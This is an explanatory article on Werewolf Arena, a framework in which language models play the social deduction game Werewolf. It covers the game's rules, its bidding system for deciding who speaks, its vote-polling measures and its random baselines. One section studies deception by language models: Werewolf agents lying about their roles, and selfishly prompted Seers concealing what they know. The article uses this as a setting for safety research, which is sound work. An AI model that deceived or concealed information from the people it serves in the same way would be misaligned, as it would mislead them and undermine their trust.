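# Werewolf Arena: bidding for the right to speak in a deception game between language models

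## The game, the agents and what Google's researchers set out to test

Werewolf Arena is a software framework in which large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the party game Werewolf against one another. It came out of Google Research in July 2024. In *Werewolf Arena*, Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen (2024) described the design, reported a first tournament between Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT models, and released the code. Werewolf is a social deduction game in which each player has a secret role. A few players know who is on their side, and the rest have to find out by talking.

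One of the two contributions Bailis and colleagues claim is a bidding system that decides who speaks next in Werewolf Arena. Before each turn, every player gives a number from 0 to 4 for how much it wants to speak, and the highest bidder speaks. A fixed order would be the easiest rule to use, but the researchers reason that people in a real discussion choose when to speak, so a test with bidding can examine when a model speaks as well as what it says.

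The other contribution is the way the paper compares language models. Bailis and colleagues keep the agent's design the same and change the language model inside it, so the models play against each other. Much of the earlier work on Werewolf aimed to build a better player. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve an agent's play. Nakamori, Huang and Cheng (2025), in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents*, describe two more attempts. The winner of the natural-language division of a 2023 Werewolf contest gave each role its own goals, and another group extracted strategies from past matches and wrote them into the agents' instructions.

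Google's researchers argue that such a contest will stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions, because nobody can "solve" Werewolf once and for all. That is plausible, but a win rate against other models depends on which models they are, and a model's score can rise simply because its opponents got worse.

### The rules

Eight players take part, two on the Werewolf team and six on the Village team.

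| Role | Players | Team | Night action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 2 | Werewolf | Choose a player to kill |
| Seer | 1 | Village | Learn one player's role |
| Doctor | 1 | Village | Protect one player from the kill |
| Villager | 4 | Village | None |

At the start, the two Werewolves know each other, and everyone else knows only their own role. Each round of the game has one night and one day. At night, the players with special roles act in secret. During the day, the survivors debate for at most eight turns and then vote on whom to exile from the game, which requires a majority.

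The game starts with two Werewolves and six players on the Village team. The Village team wins when it has exiled both Werewolves. The Werewolf team wins as soon as it has as many surviving players as the Village team. The game can stop at equal numbers because the Werewolves can then block any majority against them by voting together.

With these numbers, the Village team has little room for error. Suppose the Doctor never guesses right and every day ends in an exile. After the first night, two Werewolves face five Village players. A wrong exile makes it two against four, the second night two against three, and a second wrong exile two against two, which is a loss for the Village team. Across all the possible sequences, the Village team gets at most three votes and has to exile a Werewolf in two of them.

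Xu and colleagues used seven players, with one Villager fewer, which under the same assumptions leaves no margin for a wrong exile. After the first night, two Werewolves face four other players. A wrong exile makes it two against three, and the next night ends the game. Win rates from the seven-player and eight-player versions are therefore hard to compare, even where the roles and winning conditions match.

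The eight-player version has since become common. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of deception, uses the same roster and keeps it fixed so that runs are comparable. Other groups have reused Google's code, which has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. They include Nakamori and colleagues, and Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), whose paper *Even More Deception* adds several details about how a round runs.

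### One round, from night to vote

In an invented example, Dan and Paul are the Werewolves, Hayley is the Seer, Jacob is the Doctor and Sam is one of the four Villagers.

The secret actions all happen at once, during the night that opens play. Dan picks Sam as the victim. Paul, the other Werewolf, has no say, because the two have no private channel for agreeing on a victim and the framework avoids deadlock by letting one of them choose. Hayley investigates Dan and learns that he is a Werewolf. Jacob, the Doctor, doesn't know whom the Werewolves chose, and he protects himself. The rules allow this, and Doctors did it between about 6% and 15% of the time, depending on the model, in the ordinary games that Fauchard and colleagues ran.

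In the morning the moderator, which is part of the program, announces Sam's death but not his role, so the ordinary Villagers cannot tell whether their team has lost its Seer, its Doctor or another ordinary Villager. If Jacob had protected Sam, nobody would have died.

Seven players now debate, and each may tell the truth about its role, lie about it or say nothing about it. If Hayley reveals that she is the Seer and that Dan is a Werewolf, the Village team can act on it today, but she becomes the obvious target tonight. Dan can respond that he is the real Seer and that Hayley is lying. Paul knows that Hayley is right, and he has to decide whether to defend Dan, his partner, or join the accusers to look innocent.

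Then everyone votes simultaneously and in secret. With seven players alive, exiling someone takes four votes. If Hayley, Jacob and two of the three remaining Villagers vote for Dan, he leaves the game. If no player receives four votes, nobody leaves. The moderator again does not reveal the exiled player's role, so Hayley's allies cannot confirm that she told the truth. They can infer only that at least one Werewolf is still alive, because the game has not ended. The program checks the winning conditions after each night and each day. Here one Werewolf remains against five other players, so the second night begins.

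### The agents

Each player is an agent, meaning a language model together with the program that sends it prompts (the text it responds to) and turns its replies into moves. Werewolf Arena has a separate prompt for each kind of action, such as bidding, speaking or voting. According to Nakamori and colleagues, the prompts contain the rules of the game, the dialogue so far and some predefined strategies. Before they speak, the agents also write out reasoning that the other players never see.

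A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the program stores a record for each agent of the events that agent has observed. The results of a Seer's investigations, for instance, go into the Seer's record but not a Villager's. After each debate, the agent also writes a summary of what happened, which is added to its record for later rounds, so a poor summary may hurt its play in those rounds.

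Two further design choices guard against quirks that have little to do with playing well. The program draws the players' names from a pool of 17, and it shuffles the list of players whenever an agent has to pick from one. Bailis and colleagues, citing Xu and colleagues, note that agents of this kind tend to pick the first or last option. Without shuffling, a player could collect votes just because of its position in the list.

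Earlier research on such games, however, had found that models treat players differently according to the gender a name suggests, so Fauchard and colleagues replaced names with random strings of four letters and digits. The 2024 games used ordinary first names drawn at random, which spreads any such effect over many games but does not remove it from individual games.

Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified game is less complex than a real one, and that more sophisticated agents could play considerably better. The second point matters for reading any result from the framework, because the games measure a model inside a particular agent. For example, Nakamori and colleagues later gave up on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, because it could not play the game properly, but a year after that Fauchard and colleagues ran full sets of games with the same model. Nakamori's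 group had added steps in which agents estimated one another's roles and chose a strategy, while Fauchard's group had adapted the code to open models, so the surrounding program probably explains the difference.

### The six models

The 2024 tournament used three models from Google (Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o).

All six models are now several generations old. By February 2026, Google had moved on to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. That month, Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Werewolf would join Game Arena, a public platform where Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle pit models against each other. The 2024 scores are therefore weak evidence about how the models people use today would play.

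Fauchard and colleagues tested newer models on the same game, using Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-5 mini and the somewhat older Llama 3.3 70B. One model filled all eight seats in each game. When every player pursued its normal goal, the Village team won 70.75% of the time on average, with little difference between the models. The researchers interpret this as an inherent advantage for the Village team. Their selection of games probably overstates that advantage, because they left out games in which the first victim held a special role. A Village team that still has both its Seer and its Doctor on the first day is better off than average.

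### Lying in a role and lying unprompted

Deception in language models is hard to study because a model that says something false may simply be wrong rather than lying. Fauchard and colleagues define deception as deliberately manipulating what others believe by telling them things one believes to be false, usually to gain an advantage. In ordinary conversation, it is hard to establish what a model "believes" in any sense.

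A hidden-role game makes this much easier. The program assigns the roles, so the experimenter knows every player's role, and each player's prompt states its own. A Werewolf that says "I am a Villager" is therefore lying, unless the model has lost track of its instructions, and anyone with the game's records can check the claim. The records also include the other players' votes, which show whether they believed it.

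The Werewolf team is outnumbered three to one and can hardly win without hiding who its members are, while the Village team can hardly win without detecting the deception. *Game Arena* (2026), the technical paper on the Google and Kaggle platform, therefore recommends Werewolf as a controlled setting for safety research, since the same model has to manipulate other players in one game and detect manipulation in the next. The platform also logs every event and which players were allowed to see it, so a researcher can reconstruct what each player knew when it spoke.

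The rules require Werewolves to lie, which makes the game convenient but also limits what it can show. Sometimes the prompt even suggests the lie. In one of the strategies they wrote for their Werewolves, Nakamori and colleagues suggest pretending to be the Seer to discredit the real one. A model that then claims to be the Seer is following instructions, much as it would if a novelist asked it for a villain's speech. Its success is evidence that it can deceive, but a good Werewolf score doesn't show whether it would deceive a user who hadn't asked it to.

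Some experiments within the game come a little closer to that question. Fauchard and colleagues told one player per game to care only about its own survival, whichever team won. Seers given this instruction revealed their role in 20% of their statements, compared with 36% in ordinary games. The researchers counted set phrases, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact figures. In the reasoning the researchers read, some of these Seers had identified a Werewolf and kept quiet about it to avoid becoming the next target. The models worked out this concealment themselves from an instruction about survival. Keeping quiet is milder than lying, though, and the experimenters supplied the selfish goal that made it worthwhile.

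## How bidding decides who speaks next

When two people talk, they take turns, but in a group nobody is automatically next. Several people may want to answer the same accusation, and at the start perhaps nobody wants to go first. People sort this out with glances, pauses and half-started sentences. A language model can't, because it produces text only when a program prompts it. The program therefore needs a rule for choosing which player to prompt, and Werewolf Arena uses the players' bids to decide.

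### Earlier ways of sharing out turns

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) is the classic account of how people take turns speaking. It proposes three rules, in order of priority. If the current speaker picks someone, for example by asking that person a question, that person should speak. If not, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may carry on. Researchers who build game-playing agents still draw on this work. For example, *Beyond What to Say* (2026), which describes Werewolf agents that draft a thought before deciding whether to speak, cites it.

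Giving the turn to whichever language model starts first would favor the one with the fastest servers. Bidding avoids this problem. In the earlier *Importance-Driven Turn-Bidding for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Selfridge and Heeman (2010) had a computer and its user each bid for the turn according to how important their next utterance was. Bailis and colleagues don't cite that work, but their system extends much the same idea from two speakers to a group.

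Other Werewolf programs use a fixed-order discussion. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025), the survivors speak once each, in the order of their player numbers, so the first speaker cannot answer an accusation made later that day. The program in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) chooses the first speaker and the direction around the table at random after a night without a death, which spreads that disadvantage over many games. In the twelve-player Chinese contest that *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) analyses, the players can elect a sheriff, who chooses the direction around the table.

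Another option is to have a central manager run the conversation and pick each speaker, like the "Group Chat Manager" in an earlier system that Bailis and colleagues discuss. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) uses a simpler function to pick speakers in simulated decision meetings. A moderator speaks first, and after a judge agent checks whether the participants agree, the function calls on either an evaluator or the moderator again.

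Google's researchers rejected a manager because the players would no longer decide when to speak. In a contest, if the manager were a language model, its judgment of whose contribution mattered would also affect who won, so the result would no longer depend only on the models playing.

### The procedure

Before each turn of the debate, the program goes through the same steps:

1. Every player privately gives the program a bid, a whole number from 0 to 4.
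2. The program compares the bids, and the player with the highest bid speaks.
3. If several players share the highest bid, the program draws one of them at random. Players whom the previous speaker mentioned have a better chance in this draw.
4. The chosen player makes one public statement, and the bidding starts again for the next turn.

The prompt attaches a sentence to each number. The examples on the right are invented.

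| Bid | Wording in Werewolf Arena | A player it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "I would like to observe and listen for now." | A Villager with nothing to go on yet |
| 1 | "I have some general thoughts to share with the group." | A Villager who wants everyone to explain their suspicions |
| 2 | "I have something critical and specific to contribute to this discussion." | A player who has noticed a contradiction |
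| 3 | "It is absolutely urgent for me to speak next." | A Seer who sees the group turning on an innocent player |
| 4 | "Someone has addressed me directly and I must respond." | A player who has just heard an accusation against itself |

Bailis and colleagues introduce these as "four distinct levels", but the list has five. Fauchard and colleagues describe a five-level mechanism.

The paper does not specify whether the player who has just spoken may bid again straight away. If this is allowed, a player could make several statements in a row by bidding 4 each time. Some other systems rule this out. In the system described in *Speak for Me* (2026), an AI delegate for meetings, the last speaker cannot be chosen to speak next when nobody has explicitly addressed anyone.

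The paper also does not give the odds in a tie. Suppose a mentioned player counts as *w* tickets in the draw and any other player as one. If *k* players tie and *m* of them were mentioned, each mentioned player's chance is *w* / (*wm* + *k* − *m*). With two players tied and one of them mentioned, that player speaks half the time if *w* is 1, two thirds if *w* is 2, and three quarters if *w* is 3. Later descriptions do not settle what the odds are. Fauchard and colleagues write that the mentioned player gets priority, which could mean that it always wins the tie. *WOLF*, whose debates use an extended version of the system, has only a slight bias towards mentioned players.

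A mention counts for the tie-break only if it came in the previous turn. A player accused two turns ago can still bid 4, but gets no advantage in the tie-break from that accusation. The paper doesn't limit the rule to hostile mentions, so "I trust Jacob" would presumably help Jacob as much as "I suspect Jacob".

If every player bids 0, they all tie for the highest bid, so under a literal reading of the rule, the program picks a speaker from players who all preferred to listen. The players have no way to agree to stay silent. Bailis and colleagues suggest that a later version could end the debate once the players agree, partly because debates with few survivors sometimes became repetitive.

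The researchers capped the turns at eight so that each player would have a chance to speak in the first round, but bidding does not guarantee that every player will. After a death on the first night, seven players share the eight turns, which leaves one spare. If one player speaks three times, or two players speak twice, at least one other player says nothing before the vote.

Bidding also takes more computing than a fixed order. With seven survivors and eight turns, the program may collect up to 56 bids to produce eight statements. But researchers can see how high each player bid to speak at every turn, including the players who weren't chosen.

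### Ginger and Jackson

Bailis and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an example from one debate. The Seer has just correctly told the village that Ginger is a Werewolf. Before the next turn, Ginger and Jackson, the other Werewolf, both bid 4, while everyone else bids 0 or 2. In their private reasoning, Ginger wants to defend herself and Jackson wants to defend Ginger.

The two Werewolves tie for the highest bid, and Ginger has the better chance in the draw because the Seer's statement named her. The Seer has given the village the most valuable information in the game. It harms both Werewolves, and one of them will be the first to comment on it.

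Jackson's bid of 4 does not fit the wording of the scale. Level 4 is for a player whom someone has addressed directly, but as the paper describes the scene, the Seer exposed Ginger. Level 3, "absolutely urgent", would have described Jackson's position better. Perhaps the model took 4 to mean "as much as possible". The published rule does not check whether a bidder's reason is true, so a Werewolf that ignores the wording can outbid a Villager that follows it.

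The other players could not see the bids, which would also have been useful evidence for them. Ginger and Jackson both urgently wanted to answer an accusation against one of them, while the other players were fairly relaxed. That pattern points to a partnership before either Werewolf speaks. A researcher with the logs can see it even if Ginger wins the draw and Jackson stays silent, whereas the record of a fixed-order discussion would show only what each of them said when their turn came. But the researchers picked this one scene to explain the mechanism, and they do not report how often Werewolves rushed to defend each other in this way.

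### Why a free bid is not a price

Bidding in Werewolf Arena is better described as a priority rule than as an auction. Each player states its own priority, and the program accepts it as stated. Players have no budget, so one who bids 4 on one turn can bid 4 on every later turn.

Players in Werewolf Arena can exaggerate their bids without penalty. In a second-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, since anyone who bids more risks paying too much. Let *v* be the value to a player of speaking next, compared with letting someone else speak, and let *p(b)* be its chance of getting the turn with a bid of *b*. A higher bid never lowers *p(b)*, so the expected gain, *v* × *p(b)*, is largest at a bid of 4 whenever *v* is positive. When *v* is negative, the best bid is 0. A player who cared only about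 winning would therefore mostly bid 0 or 4, and a bid of 4 would not show how much it wanted to speak.

There is an exception when a player cares who speaks instead. Ginger might think a defence from Jackson would be more convincing than one from her, but either would be better than another speech from the Village team. She could then bid 3, which would beat the Villagers' bids of 2 but lose to Jackson's 4. To do this reliably, she would have to know Jackson's bid in advance, and they have no private channel to arrange it.

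Speaking can be risky, even though a player gives up nothing by bidding. Fauchard and colleagues point out that a silent player may look evasive, while an active one becomes more visible and more likely to be targeted. A sensible player would consider this when deciding whether it wants the turn, but once it does, the risk gives it no reason to bid 2 rather than 4.

Some later designs handle bidding differently. In WOLF, players bid from 0 to 10, and a higher bid improves the chance of speaking earlier. Frequent overbidding reduces a player's later influence, so players have a reason to save high bids for moments that matter.

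A longer scale does not help by itself. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026), a variant that adds a Jester role, also uses bids from 0 to 10, and the highest bidder speaks. Its prompt describes only the two ends of the scale, from no desire to speak to extreme eagerness, and requires the model to answer with a number and no explanation. The software toolkit LazyLLM has a similar system, with bids from 1 to 10, for simulated debates between political candidates. As described, neither system penalizes high bids.

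Players can bid high as often as they like, which causes a problem when different models play each other. On the five-point scale, one model may bid 3 in a situation that another would rate 2. The first model will then speak more often, even if the two are equally good at judging when a contribution is needed. This matters less in self-play, where the same model fills every seat. The sentences attached to the numbers probably reduce the problem by giving the models a common reference, but Jackson's bid shows that they do not remove it.

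### How an accusation affects who speaks

"Someone has addressed me directly" ranks above "absolutely urgent", so a player who follows the wording and has urgent news must wait for anyone with a question to answer. The paper does not discuss this consequence. Suppose Hayley, a Seer, wants to reveal that Dan is a Werewolf, but a Villager has just asked Jacob why he is so quiet. Jacob bids 4 because he was addressed, Hayley bids 3, and Jacob speaks. Hayley may get the next turn, but a day has only eight turns, so she cannot lose many.

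This ranking comes from Werewolf Arena's labels, and bidding doesn't require it. In Triadic Werewolf, the prompt bases bids only on how strongly a player wants to speak, so Hayley could bid 10 against Jacob's 5. The ranking does have a precedent in Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson's account of ordinary conversation, which also puts the person the speaker has picked ahead of everyone else. Similarly, Speak for Me ranks possible speakers only when no one has been explicitly addressed.

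In Werewolf, speakers often address players they suspect. Accusing a player tends to give that player the next turn, because the accusation justifies a bid of 4 and the mention helps in a tie. Fauchard and colleagues interpret the tie-break as encouraging self-defence.

An accused Werewolf benefits from speaking next because it can respond before anyone else supports the accusation. It can deny the charge, cast suspicion on the accuser or claim a role. Fauchard and colleagues collected private reasoning in which one Werewolf, after another player called its behaviour "textbook", decided to claim to be the Seer so that the others would have to choose between two vocal players. Speaking early gives such a claim more time to divide the village before the vote.

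An accused innocent gets the same turn but may be able to do less with it. An ordinary Villager has no investigation to report and can offer only a denial and its reading of the debate. A Seer or Doctor can say more, but if it reveals its role to escape exile, the Werewolves learn whom to kill that night. But an innocent player can answer questions truthfully, so it has less reason to worry about contradicting itself later.

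The rule gives guilty and innocent suspects the same right of reply, so which team gains from it depends on how well the models lie and how well they notice lies. Even a Werewolf's persuasive reply helps the Village team somewhat, because the others can compare it with later events. That is a good reason to let the accused answer, but a weaker reason to let them answer before everyone else speaks, since another Villager's evidence might be more useful at that moment than a denial.

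Players can also use mentions to bring in someone who would rather stay quiet. In the games that Fauchard and colleagues ran, Villagers called on silent players to speak, and one Werewolf reasoned that it had to speak because another player had pointed out its silence. It then planned to agree with the group's caution while casting doubt on the two players leading the discussion. Players don't have to respond, and an accused player may bid 0, though silence right after an accusation could look suspicious.

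The Werewolves can use the same device. A Werewolf can end its turn with a question to its partner, who then has an honest reason to bid 4. Two players who keep accusing each other can also hold the floor, because each accusation gives the accused grounds to bid 4. Four such exchanges would use up the whole debate, and the remaining players would have to vote without having spoken. Any of them could break in by also bidding 4, but only by overstating its case, as Jackson did. These possibilities follow from the rule, and Bailis and colleagues do not report how often they occurred.

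### How the models bid in 2024

Bailis and colleagues plotted the bids at each turn of the debate. Most players bid 0 at the start, when they had little information, and more of them wanted to take part as the debate went on. Among players the previous speaker had mentioned, around 40% of bids were 4, and this share stayed roughly steady throughout.

The researchers plausibly attribute the early zero bids to a lack of information, since on the first day an ordinary Villager knows only whether someone has died. But the bidding scale may also explain part of the later rise. The top level is for players whom someone else has addressed, which nobody can truthfully claim before anyone has spoken. Each statement that names a player then gives that player a reason to bid at that level. The models might therefore bid higher later in the day even if their general interest in speaking had not changed.

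Because opening bids are low, a player can win the first turn and choose the first topic by bidding 1 when everyone else bids 0. A model that habitually bids slightly higher than the others will often speak first, and GPT-4 bid higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro when they played as Werewolves.

The 40% figure suggests that the models responded to being mentioned, but it is hard to say how much. The paper compares mentioned players with all players, including the mentioned ones, which makes the difference harder to judge. A player can also be mentioned without being addressed. If someone says "I agree with Sam's point about the vote", Sam has no question to answer and could reasonably bid 0. The other 60% of bids are therefore not necessarily failures to follow the scale.

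Those lower bids show that the models were not simply claiming the floor whenever someone named them. In the scene with Ginger, some of the other players bid 2, which a purely strategic bidder would seldom need to do. The models seem to have treated the scale largely as a question about their situation and answered it more or less sincerely, which makes the 2024 bids more informative than the incentives alone would suggest. But the rule does not enforce this sincerity, and a model trained to win these games might well learn to bid 4 whenever it wanted to speak.

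Like the 2024 scores, these bids come from models that newer ones have since replaced. In their 2026 games with newer models, Fauchard and colleagues measured how often players spoke but did not report the bids. They compared players with ordinary goals, players who cared only about surviving and players who secretly worked against their own team. The differences in speaking frequency varied with the model and the role, and no consistent pattern separated the three kinds of player. Speaking frequency is therefore a poor guide to a player's goals, even when players choose how hard to compete for turns.

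## How debate turns into votes, and what the no-communication baseline measures

A bid shows how much a player wanted to speak, but not whether its speech changed anyone's mind. The vote comes at the end of the day, after up to eight speeches, so it can't show which of them mattered. Bailis and colleagues therefore polled the players throughout the debate. They also simulated a village in which nobody can talk, to estimate how much the debate affects the outcome.

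### Polling after every turn

After each public statement, the program asks the players whom they would vote to exile at that point. These answers, called synthetic votes, don't affect the game, and the program doesn't store them in the players' records, so no player remembers its earlier answers. A show of hands among people would be less neutral, because people can see how others vote and may not want to contradict themselves in public.

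The paper follows the synthetic votes through one debate. The Seer is called Ginger (the program draws new names for each game, so she is not the Werewolf from the earlier example). She correctly announces that Derek is a Werewolf, and the village immediately splits between players who believe her and players who suspect her. Derek defends himself by claiming a role he doesn't have and accusing someone else. A previously unconvinced Villager now suspects Derek, but the Doctor still suspects Ginger. Then another player, Tyler, backs Ginger and points out Derek's suspicious behaviour, and the Doctor's vote moves to Derek.

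The final vote alone would have shown only that the Doctor sided with the Seer. The polls also show that the Seer's word alone did not persuade the Doctor, and that Derek's lie seems to have turned a vote against him. An accused Werewolf can therefore make its own position worse by replying.

The order of events suggests what caused each change but doesn't prove it. A language model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and nobody replayed the debate without Tyler's statement. This is also only one debate, which the researchers picked as an illustration. Across the tournament, villages believed a Seer much more often with some models than with others.

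### Measuring agreement

To follow agreement over many debates, the researchers used voting entropy, which they adapted from Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is player i's share of the votes, and the sum runs over every player who received a vote. The result, in bits, is 0 when all the votes go to one player and rises as they spread out.

Suppose seven players split their votes 4-2-1. The shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and each share is multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of its inverse:

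H = (4/7 × 0.81) + (2/7 × 1.81) + (1/7 × 2.81) ≈ 1.38 bits

With a 7-0-0 split, the only share is 1, its logarithm is 0, and so H is 0. The table gives some other cases.

| Split of seven votes | Entropy (bits) | Does anyone leave? |
|---|---|---|
| 7-0-0 | 0 | Yes |
| 6-1 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 4-2-1 | 1.38 | Yes |
| 3-3-1 | 1.45 | No |
| 4-1-1-1 | 1.66 | Yes |
| One vote for each player | 2.81 | No |

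Lower entropy doesn't always mean that a vote produces a majority. A 3-3-1 split has lower entropy than 4-1-1-1, but only the second has a majority. Entropy also doesn't measure whether the village has found the right player. H falls just as much when everyone agrees to exile the Seer as when everyone agrees to exile a Werewolf.

A later benchmark, *WOLF*, fills part of that gap by recording whom the players suspect. Suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60% across the rounds, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor settled at around 44–46%. The players got better at telling the teams apart, though the difference in suspicion was modest.

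Bailis and colleagues averaged the entropy at each turn, separately for each round. It fell as the debates went on, and it fell most in the early rounds. The researchers attribute this to players' greater uncertainty at the start of the game. Later rounds also have fewer players, which lowers the highest possible entropy from 2.81 bits with seven players to 1.58 with three, so entropy has less room to fall.

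On average, a majority formed between the second and fifth turns, depending on the round. Small groups again have an advantage because they reach a majority more easily: three players need only two matching votes, while seven need four. A majority in the polls can also disappear before the real vote.

The researchers credit bidding with bringing out decisive information early. That could be right, since a Seer with urgent news can bid to speak next instead of waiting its turn. But they ran no fixed-order games for comparison, so the claim is untested. The same models might have agreed just as quickly in a fixed order, especially if the Seer spoke early. Later experiments with models newer than those of 2024 did vary the speaking order.

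Early agreement can hurt the Village team. If a Werewolf wins the first turn and persuades the others to suspect an innocent player, entropy drops quickly and the Village team loses a member.

### A village that cannot talk

To put a value on communication, Bailis and colleagues simulated the game without language models or debate. Their printed pseudo-code, a plain outline of the program, works like this:

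1. The program makes two of the eight players Werewolves and one of the other six the Doctor. Nobody is the Seer in this version.
2. At night, the Werewolves attack a random member of the Village team, and the Doctor protects a random player. The victim dies unless the two choices match.
3. By day, each member of the Village team votes for a random player other than itself. Each Werewolf votes for a random member of the Village team.
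4. As in the real game, a player leaves only with more than half of the votes.
5. The cycle repeats until both Werewolves are gone or the Village team no longer outnumbers them.

The Village team won 1.2% of 100,000 simulated games. Werewolf Arena presents this as evidence that strategic communication is critical to overcoming the Werewolves' information advantage.

The probabilities can also be calculated exactly from these steps. The result is 1.16%, so the pseudo-code accounts for the figure. The same calculation shows why the Village team loses so often.

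Unless the Doctor guesses right, seven players are alive on the first day, and an exile takes four votes. Only the five members of the Village team can vote for a Werewolf, and each of them picks a particular Werewolf with probability 1/6. The chance that at least four of the five pick that same Werewolf is

(5 × 5 + 1) / 6⁵ = 26/7,776, or about 0.33%.

Players vote out one of the two Werewolves on the first day in about 0.7% of games. They vote out a member of the Village team in about 5.5%, partly because the Werewolves add their votes. In the remaining 94%, the votes are too scattered to remove anyone.

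The Werewolves kill again that night. If the next day also passes without an exile and the Doctor never saves anyone, the third day begins with two Werewolves and three others. Those three must all vote for the same Werewolf, which has a chance of 2 × (1/4)³, or 1/32. After another night, two members of the Village team remain, and both must vote for the last Werewolf, which has a chance of 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. The chance of both steps succeeding is 1/128, or about 0.8%, which is about two-thirds of 1.2%.

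The simulated village thus fails mainly because its votes rarely fall on the same Werewolf. On most days it votes nobody out, and the Werewolves keep killing at night.

### What changes when somebody leaves every day

The result looks very different if one random player leaves every day, even if there is also no Doctor to help.

Seven players remain after the first night, and two of them are Werewolves. With probability 2/7, the first exile removes a Werewolf. After the next night, there are five players with one Werewolf among them. The village catches it that day with probability 1/5. If it misses, which happens with probability 4/5, one more night leaves three players and a final chance of 1/3. The Village team's chance from this point is

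1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15.

With probability 5/7, the first exile removes a member of the Village team instead. Two Werewolves then face three others the next day, and another mistake would lose the game. The village has to exile one Werewolf now, with probability 2/5, and the other from the last three players, with probability 1/3. That gives 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15. Altogether, the Village team wins with probability

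2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35, or about 23%.

| | Random votes, strict majority, with a Doctor | Random exile every day, no Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf leaves on the first day (seven alive) | 0.7% | 28.6% |
| Village player leaves on the first day | 5.5% | 71.4% |
| Nobody leaves on the first day | 94% | 0% |
| Village team wins the game | 1.2% | 23% |

The second column is a standard model in the mathematics of the game, which is also known as Mafia. Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, wrote the Werewolf team's winning chance with *n* players and *m* Werewolves as

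w(n, m) = (n − m)/n × w(n − 2, m) + m/n × w(n − 2, m − 1).

Each day and night together remove two players. The formula has one term for exiling a member of the Village team and one for exiling a Werewolf. With seven players, two of them Werewolves, the Werewolves' chance of winning is 27/35 and the Village team's is 8/35.

Without special roles, exiling players at random is the village's best strategy. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) proved this in *Mafia* for players who reveal nothing through their behaviour. The Werewolves can copy anything the innocent players do, so no strategy can identify the Werewolves better than chance.

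The village can also arrange such an exile by talking. In Braverman and colleagues' method, every player announces a number, the sum determines which player is selected, and everyone is supposed to vote for that player. This also works under Werewolf Arena's strict-majority rule. While the game continues, the Village team has enough votes to exile a Werewolf whenever one is selected, so its chance of winning stays at 8/35 even without a Doctor.

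Just by agreeing on a target, the players in this village raise their chance of winning from about 1% to 23%, without detecting a lie or learning anyone's role. The 1.2% baseline removes coordination as well as information and persuasion, so it can't show how much of the debate's value comes from reasoning about who is lying.

The choice of baseline changes how impressive a model looks. The Village team won 70.75% of the ordinary games that Fauchard and colleagues ran with newer models, about 59 times the silent village's rate but only three times the rate under random exile. The Seer and the Doctor account for some of the remaining difference.

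The lottery works only if the players announce their numbers at the same time, though. If they speak one after another, the last speaker knows the running total and can choose a number that makes the lottery pick someone else. In Werewolf Arena, a Werewolf could try to speak last by bidding 0 until the others had spoken. Braverman and colleagues suggest that a trusted moderator could collect the numbers and reveal them all at once.

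Other versions of the game use different voting rules. The blog post *werewolf social deduction agentbeats* (2026) describes a version with the same eight roles in which the player with the most votes leaves. In Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, a benchmark for language models, an elected mayor breaks ties. The 1.2% baseline does not apply to such games, because scattered votes can still remove someone.

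Random votes under a most-votes rule would not quite match a fair lottery either. With seven players alive and the voting pattern of the simulation, a Werewolf receives 0.83 votes on average and a member of the Village team 1.07, because the Werewolves don't vote for each other. Without a Doctor, the village would therefore win somewhat less than 23% of games.

The village is sometimes better off exiling nobody. Brand (2026), in *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)*, gives the example of four players, one of them Mafia, with no detective. If they exile someone at random, they have a one in four chance of winning, because a mistake loses the game that night. If they wait, three players remain the next day and the chance is one in three. Werewolf Arena can reach the same position after the Doctor has saved someone. The strict-majority rule lets the village wait, but the simulated players do so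 by accident.

### The trusted Seer and the reported 100%

Bailis and colleagues ran the simulation again with a Seer. Each night, the Seer investigates a random player it has not yet checked. When it finds a Werewolf, it says so, everyone believes it, and the Werewolf leaves the game immediately without a vote. They report that the Village team won 100% of these games.

The printed pseudo-code cannot produce that result. On the first night, the Werewolves attack the Seer with probability 1/6, and the Doctor protects someone else with probability 7/8. The Seer therefore dies that night in 1/6 × 7/8 = 7/48 of games, or 14.6%. The attack comes before the investigation, so a Seer killed that night learns nothing. The other players then play as a silent village and lose about 99% of the time.

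These games alone limit the Village team to a win rate of about 86%. Working through the remaining branches by hand lowers the figure to roughly 47%. Both figures are calculated from the printed steps and do not appear in the paper. The code the researchers ran may have differed from those steps.

The pseudo-code makes it slightly easier for the Village team to win than in the real game, because it checks for a winner only before each night, not after. A Seer left alone with the last Werewolf would have lost the real game, but in the simulation it can still investigate the Werewolf and win.

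A trusted Seer would still help the village win much more often, since 47% is about 40 times the silent village's rate. But the published procedure doesn't show that the role is close to decisive on its own, which is what the contrast between 1.2% and 100% suggests.

The simulated Seer also wastes much of what it learns, because it speaks only when it finds a Werewolf. If it clears an innocent player, the others don't find out and may vote for that player the same day.

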